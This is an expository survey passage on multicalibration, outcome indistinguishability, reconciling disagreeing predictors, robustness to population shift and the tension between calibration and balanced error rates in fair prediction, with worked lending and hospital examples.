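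For a language model, the individual can be a question and the outcome whether the model's answer is correct. If the confidence scores are multicalibrated, 80 percent of the answers scored 0.8 are correct on every listed topic, not just on average. Ye and Li describe a method of this kind that Detommaso and colleagues proposed in 2024 for detecting made-up answers. It forms groups either by clustering texts with similar meaning or by having a language model label them. Hansen and colleagues note that the standard algorithm also overfitted in this setting, and that Detommaso and colleagues countered this by stopping early and adapting the intervals of predictions. Detommaso and colleagues aimed to improve confidence scores overall and did not report errors for protected groups.

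All of these methods need to know the outcomes. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, show how to estimate the error without them in some cases. Suppose a hospital has a sample of confirmed cases and a random sample of patients whose outcomes it does not know. It also knows π, the share of all patients who have the outcome. For any set of people A, which may depend on the predictions, the size-weighted error is

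π · (share of the cases in A) − (average over all patients of p(x) inside A and 0 outside).

In the earlier example with groups S and T, half of the 400 people have the outcome, so π = 0.5. Let A be the members of S with a prediction of 0.2. A contains 40 of the 200 cases and 100 of the 400 people, so the error is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. This matches the true error, since A has 40 cases but the predictions imply 20, a difference of 20 people out of 400. If the hospital wrongly believed that π was 0.6, it would calculate an error of 0.07.

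The same idea works with two samples that contain no confirmed cases, as long as the share of cases in each is known and the two shares differ. The closer the shares are, the more noise the calculation adds. With finitely many groups and intervals, the estimation error shrinks like 1/√n, as it does with full labels. In experiments on real data, Futami and Ishida found that such estimates can track those based on the true outcomes, and that models trained on incomplete labels were often less well calibrated.

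Data may lack group membership, for example when a bank is not allowed to record race. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) corrects predictions on groups whose membership another model has guessed, and shows that this lowers an upper bound on the errors in the true groups. Its tests used census data on about 200,000 Californians and a set of chest X-rays. The bound is more useful when the guesses are more accurate. If they are wrong for 3 percent of the population, the size-weighted error on a true group can exceed that on the guessed group by up to 0.03. For a group that makes up 10 percent of the population, that is an extra error of up to 0.3 among its members.

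### From a list of groups to a trained test

Finding small errors on 20 groups doesn't show that errors are small on any other group. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 59,049 groups if each attribute can be set to yes, set to no, or ignored. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about the correction algorithms, whose guarantees cover only groups specified in advance or flagged by the algorithm's search.

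If an auditor draws 1,000 groups independently at random and none has an error above some limit, then with 95 percent confidence the chance that another group drawn the same way exceeds the limit is at most about 0.3 percent. But multicalibration requires a small error on every group in the class, and the sample may have missed the worst one. Finding a single group with a large error is enough to disprove multicalibration, as long as the auditor accounts for noise and for the number of groups examined.

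An auditor can train a model to look for errors instead of listing groups to check. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (Chen and Lei, 2026) develops such a test from outcome indistinguishability. The auditor takes held-out records with real outcomes and makes a copy of each, with an outcome simulated from the prediction. The auditor trains a distinguisher on part of the data to score simulated cases higher than real ones. On the rest, the auditor pairs every simulated case with every real one and calculates the share of pairs in which the simulated case scores higher. If the predictions are correct, this share should be close to 0.5. Repeating the procedure with the two parts swapped uses all the data.

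In the example with S, T and savings accounts, the best distinguisher reaches 0.63, counting ties as half. In general, for yes-or-no outcomes, the best distinguisher's excess over 0.5 is between half the average gap |p(x) − p*(x)| and the full average gap. In this example, the average gap is 0.2 and the excess is 0.13. Since no real model is perfect, Chen and Lei let the auditor set a tolerance and test whether the excess is larger than that. The auditor doesn't need the model's code, only outcomes simulated from its predictions. The method also works when there are more than two possible outcomes.

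This test is stricter in principle than multicalibration. The constant prediction of 0.5 is calibrated on both S and T, but its average gap from the true probabilities is 0.3, so a good distinguisher would detect the error. In practice, the test is only as strong as the distinguisher the auditor can train. If the outcome is the parity of many random bits and the prediction is always 0.5, a distinguisher built from shallow decision trees does no better than chance, so the predictor passes despite an average gap of 0.5 from the true probabilities.

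## What the guarantees say about an individual, and what they leave out

A predictor can pass every test an auditor can train and still give some person a number far from their true probability. Statisticians and philosophers disagree about what a probability means for an event that happens only once, and therefore about whether that number is a mistake about the person. Even someone who accepts p*(x) as a person's true probability may object to decisions based on it, because the data are biased or because accurate predictions can still produce more errors for some people than for others.

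### The probability of a one-off event

In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87 percent. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, thinks the figure came from a genetics company's website, which gave risks of "up to 87%" for people with a mutation in either of two genes. The company was describing a group, but Jolie presented the figure as her own risk.

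Dawid reviews nine interpretations of probability, some of which apply to groups and others to individuals. For a frequentist, a probability is the rate of an outcome in a long series of similar cases. For a personalist, it is the odds at which a particular person would bet given their information, so two people can assign different probabilities to the same event without either being wrong. A propensity is a tendency of the single case itself, but Dawid finds little guidance on how to measure one except through frequencies.

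Frequencies run into the reference class problem because everyone belongs to many groups with different rates. In the earlier example with groups S and T, take a member of S who has a savings account. The outcome rate is 0.5 in S, 0.8 among account holders and 0.6 among members of S with an account. Always choosing the narrowest group doesn't solve the problem, because each further attribute shrinks the group until only one person is left and the rate is 0 or 1. Dawid sees little evidence that the rates settle at a stable value before that point. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) describes the same problem in medicine, where valid models using different risk factors can give the same patient very different risks.

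Dawid then starts instead from forecasts for individuals and checks them against groups. If two forecasters have the same information, and both are calibrated on every subset of cases that a computation can select using that information, their forecasts must converge as the number of cases grows without limit. This comes close to defining individual risk, but changing the forecasts for any finite number of people would not affect the limit, so the result doesn't determine any particular person's risk. No method can guarantee forecasts that pass all these checks, either. Dawid concludes that a risk is always relative to the information used and that, because "there are no such things" as objective individual risks, nobody should judge forecasts by their distance from them.

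### What passing the tests establishes

Outcome indistinguishability (OI) doesn't require an answer to the philosophical question. Dwork and colleagues imagine that Nature assigns each person a probability, but allow all of these probabilities to be 0 or 1. A predictor is good enough if no test in the chosen class can refute it from the outcomes. In the earlier example of two halves with certain but opposite outcomes, Nature is deterministic, yet predicting 1/2 for everyone passes because no efficient test can tell the halves apart. Dwork and colleagues compare such a predictor to a scientific hypothesis that no feasible observation can falsify.

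They also acknowledge that one can learn an "incorrect model" that no efficient inspection will detect. Someone with much more computing power, or with one more attribute in the records, might be able to separate the two halves in the example. Detailed records don't prevent this. Dwork and colleagues note that a genome identifies almost everyone uniquely but doesn't determine whether they can repay a loan. So when a prediction of 0.5 passes the tests, nobody with these tests and these records can show it to be wrong, but the person may not have an even chance.

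### Two predictors that disagree about a person

Two predictors can both be multicalibrated and still disagree about the same person. In the example with S and T, the constant prediction of 0.5 is multicalibrated, and so is the corrected predictor. The corrected predictor gives 0.4 or 0.6 in S and 0 or 1 in T, with the higher value for account holders. If the outcome is repayment and the cut-off for a loan is 0.7, an account holder in T gets a loan under the corrected predictor but not under the constant one. The agnostic guarantee also allows such disagreement, since two rules can tie for the lowest loss in C and disagree about many people.

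Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) reply in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* that the disagreement supplies a new test. The test applies to the people whose first prediction is more than 0.2 below the second, who are the 100 account holders in T. The first predictor implies that 50 of them will repay and the second that all 100 will, so at least one predictor is wrong about this group, and outcome data can show which. All 100 repay, so the first predictor's value for them rises to 1. The same kind of test on the 100 people in T without an account lowers their value from 0.5 to 0. These two corrections reduce the first predictor's squared loss from 0.25 to 0.125. The two predictors still differ by 0.1 in S, which is within the tolerance.

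The general argument doesn't require knowing p*. Suppose two predictors differ by more than 0.1 for 10 percent of the population. For at least half of these people, the difference has the same sign. They form a group of at least 5 percent of the population on which the predictors' averages are more than 0.1 apart. At least one average is therefore more than 0.05 away from the group's outcome rate, whatever that rate is. Correcting that predictor on the group lowers its squared loss by at least 0.05 × 0.05² = 0.000125. Roth and colleagues round each correction to a grid, which can remove up to half of this gain. Since no loss can fall below 0, two predictors that start with losses of 0.16 each need at most about 5,100 corrections before they agree to within 0.1 on more than 90 percent of people.

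The data requirement doesn't depend on how complicated the predictors are. Ignoring logarithms, on the order of 1/(α³ε²) fresh examples are enough to leave at most a fraction α of people with a gap above ε. For α = ε = 0.1, that is 100,000 examples, compared with about 1,000 for estimating the outcome rate of one group that makes up a tenth of the population. The corrected predictors may lie outside the class the originals came from. Roth and colleagues argue that equally accurate models so often disagree in practice because ordinary training searches only a fixed class, and a better predictor exists outside it. A correction may upset calibration on some group in C, but the usual loop can repair that. Both procedures lower the same squared loss, so alternating between them also terminates.

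Two reconciled predictors can still differ by more than ε on a share α of people. Roth and colleagues set both values to 0.01 and consider a man called Kasey, who belongs to that 1 percent. They suggest sending such cases to a panel of experts or using whichever prediction is more favourable to him, which is practical because the cases are few. But with these values, the bound on the number of examples is 10 billion, so most institutions would have to accept many more people in Kasey's position. The disagreements may also be concentrated in one group. In a group that makes up a share γ of the population, the two average predictions can differ by as much as α/γ + ε. With the same values, this is 0.11 for a group of 10 percent. For a group of 1 percent it is more than 1, which is no limit on the difference between two probabilities.

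Small differences between predictions also matter when the predictions fall on opposite sides of a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.6, predictions of 0.595 and 0.605 lead to opposite decisions. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes an extension by Du and co-authors that also makes the two predictors agree on the best action for each person.

Agreement between forecasters also doesn't prove that they are right. Roth and colleagues compare a world where it rains each day with probability 1/2 with one where God chose the rainy days at random before the start of time. You can't tell these worlds apart from outcomes alone, and two forecasters who always say 1/2 have nothing to reconcile in either. But if a third forecaster predicts new days more accurately, the other two have to give up their model. The corrections always reduce the squared distance to p*, but they stop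 once the available predictors agree, even if those predictors are still far from p*.

### Forecasters who know the test

Comparing two predictors can reveal more than testing one alone. Research on forecasting had established this for daily forecasts, where the forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast. Suppose an opponent controls the weather and makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. Any definite number the forecaster announces is off by at least 0.5. A forecaster who picks the number at random can still be calibrated, even if the opponent knows the method, as long as the opponent doesn't know the day's draw. In 1998 Foster and Vohra gave a method of this kind that is calibrated on every sequence of weather without knowing any meteorology.

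Sandroni extended the result in 2003 from calibration to tests in general. Suppose a forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes a given test at least 95 percent of the time, whatever those probabilities are. Then some randomized method without that knowledge also passes at least 95 percent of the time, on any sequence. A forecaster who knew how the weather was generated could pass by announcing the true probabilities, and a minimax theorem then implies that a single randomized strategy works however the weather is generated. As Dwork and colleagues note, the proof doesn't construct the strategy.

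Such a test therefore cannot distinguish knowledge from clever adaptation when it is applied to one forecaster. Roth and colleagues cite two papers from 2008 which show that comparing forecasters can. In one, Feinberg and Stewart check calibration separately for each pair of forecasts. If one forecaster says 0.3 and the other says 0.6 on many of the same days, the frequency of rain on those days cannot match both forecasts.

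With random samples, the predictor is fixed before the auditor draws the test cases, so it can't adapt to their outcomes. To pass, it must have the right outcome rates for the groups in C, and apart from luck, those rates can only come from data or other knowledge of the population. Passing is therefore evidence of such knowledge, but only of the kind that C can check. A developer who knows the auditor will look only at S and T can submit 0.5 for everyone and pass without learning anything about savings accounts.

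### What the data and the class leave out

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues designed multicalibration to prevent discrimination that arises when an algorithm analyses data, and they say it does not address unfairness in the data themselves. If a lender has made few loans in a community, it has too few outcomes to identify the qualified members. If the records show only that people belong to the community, even p* assigns every member the same probability, however many loans the lender makes. Multicalibration also depends only on the joint distribution of records, predictions and outcomes, so it can't show whether a group's low repayment rate reflects past discrimination or something else.

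The choice of C is another limit. Whoever chooses the attributes, the complexity of the groups and the smallest share of the population a group can have also decides whose complaints the guarantee covers. A very rich class isn't always an option, because it requires more data. Jessica Hullman, writing on a statistics blog in 2024, doubts that enough data exist for problems with many attributes, and mentions medical researchers who regard calibration for every combination of attributes as utopian. Multicalibration is less demanding, since it requires calibration only for the groups in C.

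Roth and colleagues propose to share this decision by making models "contestable". Anyone may file a complaint by naming a group, and the owner keeps a data sample for checking complaints. If the group is large enough and its outcome rate is far enough from the model's average prediction for it, the owner must correct the model. Each correction lowers the squared loss, so only a limited number of complaints can succeed. One sample can therefore handle a number of complaints exponential in its size. This lets outsiders add groups that the developer overlooked, but it doesn't help groups that are too small or that can't be identified from the records.

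### When the population changes

The guarantees so far assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the sample. Suppose a hospital trains a predictor on its patients, 20 percent of whom are over 65. Its predictions are 0.20 too low for these patients and 0.05 too high for the rest, so the average prediction over all patients is correct. At a second hospital, where 60 percent of patients are over 65, the same predictor is 0.10 too low on average.

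Multiaccuracy on the right class prevents this. Let w(x) be the frequency of a record at the new hospital divided by its frequency at the old one, which is 3 for older patients and 0.5 for younger ones. If people with the same record have the same outcome rate in both places, then

E_new[y − p(x)] = E_old[w(x)(y − p(x))].

The right-hand side is the multiaccuracy error for the function w at the old hospital. If C contains w, that error is small, and so is the average error at the new hospital. If C contains only the two age groups, each with an error of at most τ, the average error at the new hospital is at most 3τ + 0.5τ = 3.5τ. Roth proves the corresponding result for multicalibration, under which the predictor stays calibrated at the new hospital. If C contains only an approximation to w, the calibration error there can grow by at most the average gap between w and the approximation. With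 a calibrated predictor, the new hospital can also estimate, before it knows any outcomes, how often its decisions will be wrong.

The standard alternative, propensity reweighting, reweights the old data by an estimate of w. *HappyMap* (2023) points out that estimating w at training time requires records from the new population. A predictor that is multiaccurate on C needs no such records, and its estimate of the average outcome is nearly as good as the one from the best weights in C. Kim and co-authors named this property "universal adaptability" in 2022. *Multi-CATE* (2024) describes it as a small bias under any of a broad class of unknown shifts, and applies it to estimating treatment effects. *Multicalibration Boosting* cites two recent studies in which multicalibrated predictors matched and often outperformed reweighting, both overall and within subgroups.

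The reply is only partial, because it assumes that outcome rates for a given record stay the same. Suppose the second hospital has the same mix of patients but a new treatment that halves every patient's risk. Then w is 1 for everyone, yet every prediction is twice as high as it should be. No group defined by the records could have prevented this. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that such changes are especially common in tabular data, where variables are often missing. It extends multicalibration to groups that depend on the outcome as well as the record. But the class must then contain a function describing each possible change, so someone has to anticipate the kinds of change that might occur.

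### Calibration and equal error rates

Even with perfect data and a stable population, calibration conflicts with balance, another common idea of fairness. Balance requires average predictions to be equal across groups, both among people who have the outcome and among those who don't. Three 2017 papers cited by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that a predictor can satisfy calibration and balance together only in special cases.

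A short calculation shows why. In a group with outcome rate b, let m₁ be the average prediction among people with the outcome and m₀ the average among those without it. If the predictor is calibrated on the group, its average prediction is b, so b·m₁ + (1 − b)·m₀ = b, and therefore

m₀ = b(1 − m₁)/(1 − b).

If two groups have the same m₁ and the same m₀, then either they have the same outcome rate or m₁ = 1, which means perfect prediction. S and T have the same outcome rate, and predicting 0.5 for everyone is both calibrated and balanced on them, though it ignores the savings accounts.

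The rain forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2 for the two cities in the earlier example are calibrated but not balanced, and better forecasts would not change that. If better forecasts averaged 0.9 on rainy days in both cities, calibration would require them to average 0.4 on sunny days in the first city and 0.025 in the second. Forecasting 0.5 in both cities would achieve balance, but it would raise the squared loss from 0.16 to 0.25 and mislead people in both.

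Hébert-Johnson and colleagues conclude that unequal error rates are not necessarily a sign of discrimination, because nobody could have picked out the first city's sunny days in advance. In another example they cite, the strongest students of one group apply to engineering and the strongest students of another apply to business. Forcing balance among the applicants to each subject would then be unfair to qualified applicants from both groups.

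The case for corrective measures starts with the people affected by the errors. If the two cities were communities and rain were repayment, everyone in the second community who would have repaid would receive a prediction of 0.2, and a lender with a cut-off of 0.5 would refuse them all. If repayment is rare there because past discrimination lowered people's salaries, accurate predictions carry that disadvantage into the next round of loans. Supporters of balance can therefore accept that it departs from p*. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the supporters' reply as "yes, and purposely so!" They cite 2016 work by Hardt and co-authors that promotes equal error rates as a form of "corrective discrimination", and agree that such measures are important in many settings.

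The mathematics can't settle this dispute over whether a group's outcome rate is a legitimate basis for treating its members differently. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues suggest studying corrective measures that start from a multicalibrated predictor. A lender could, for example, keep the predictions accurate but lower the cut-off for a disadvantaged community. It would then know in advance that about 60 of every 100 additional loans to members with a predicted repayment probability of 0.4 would default.
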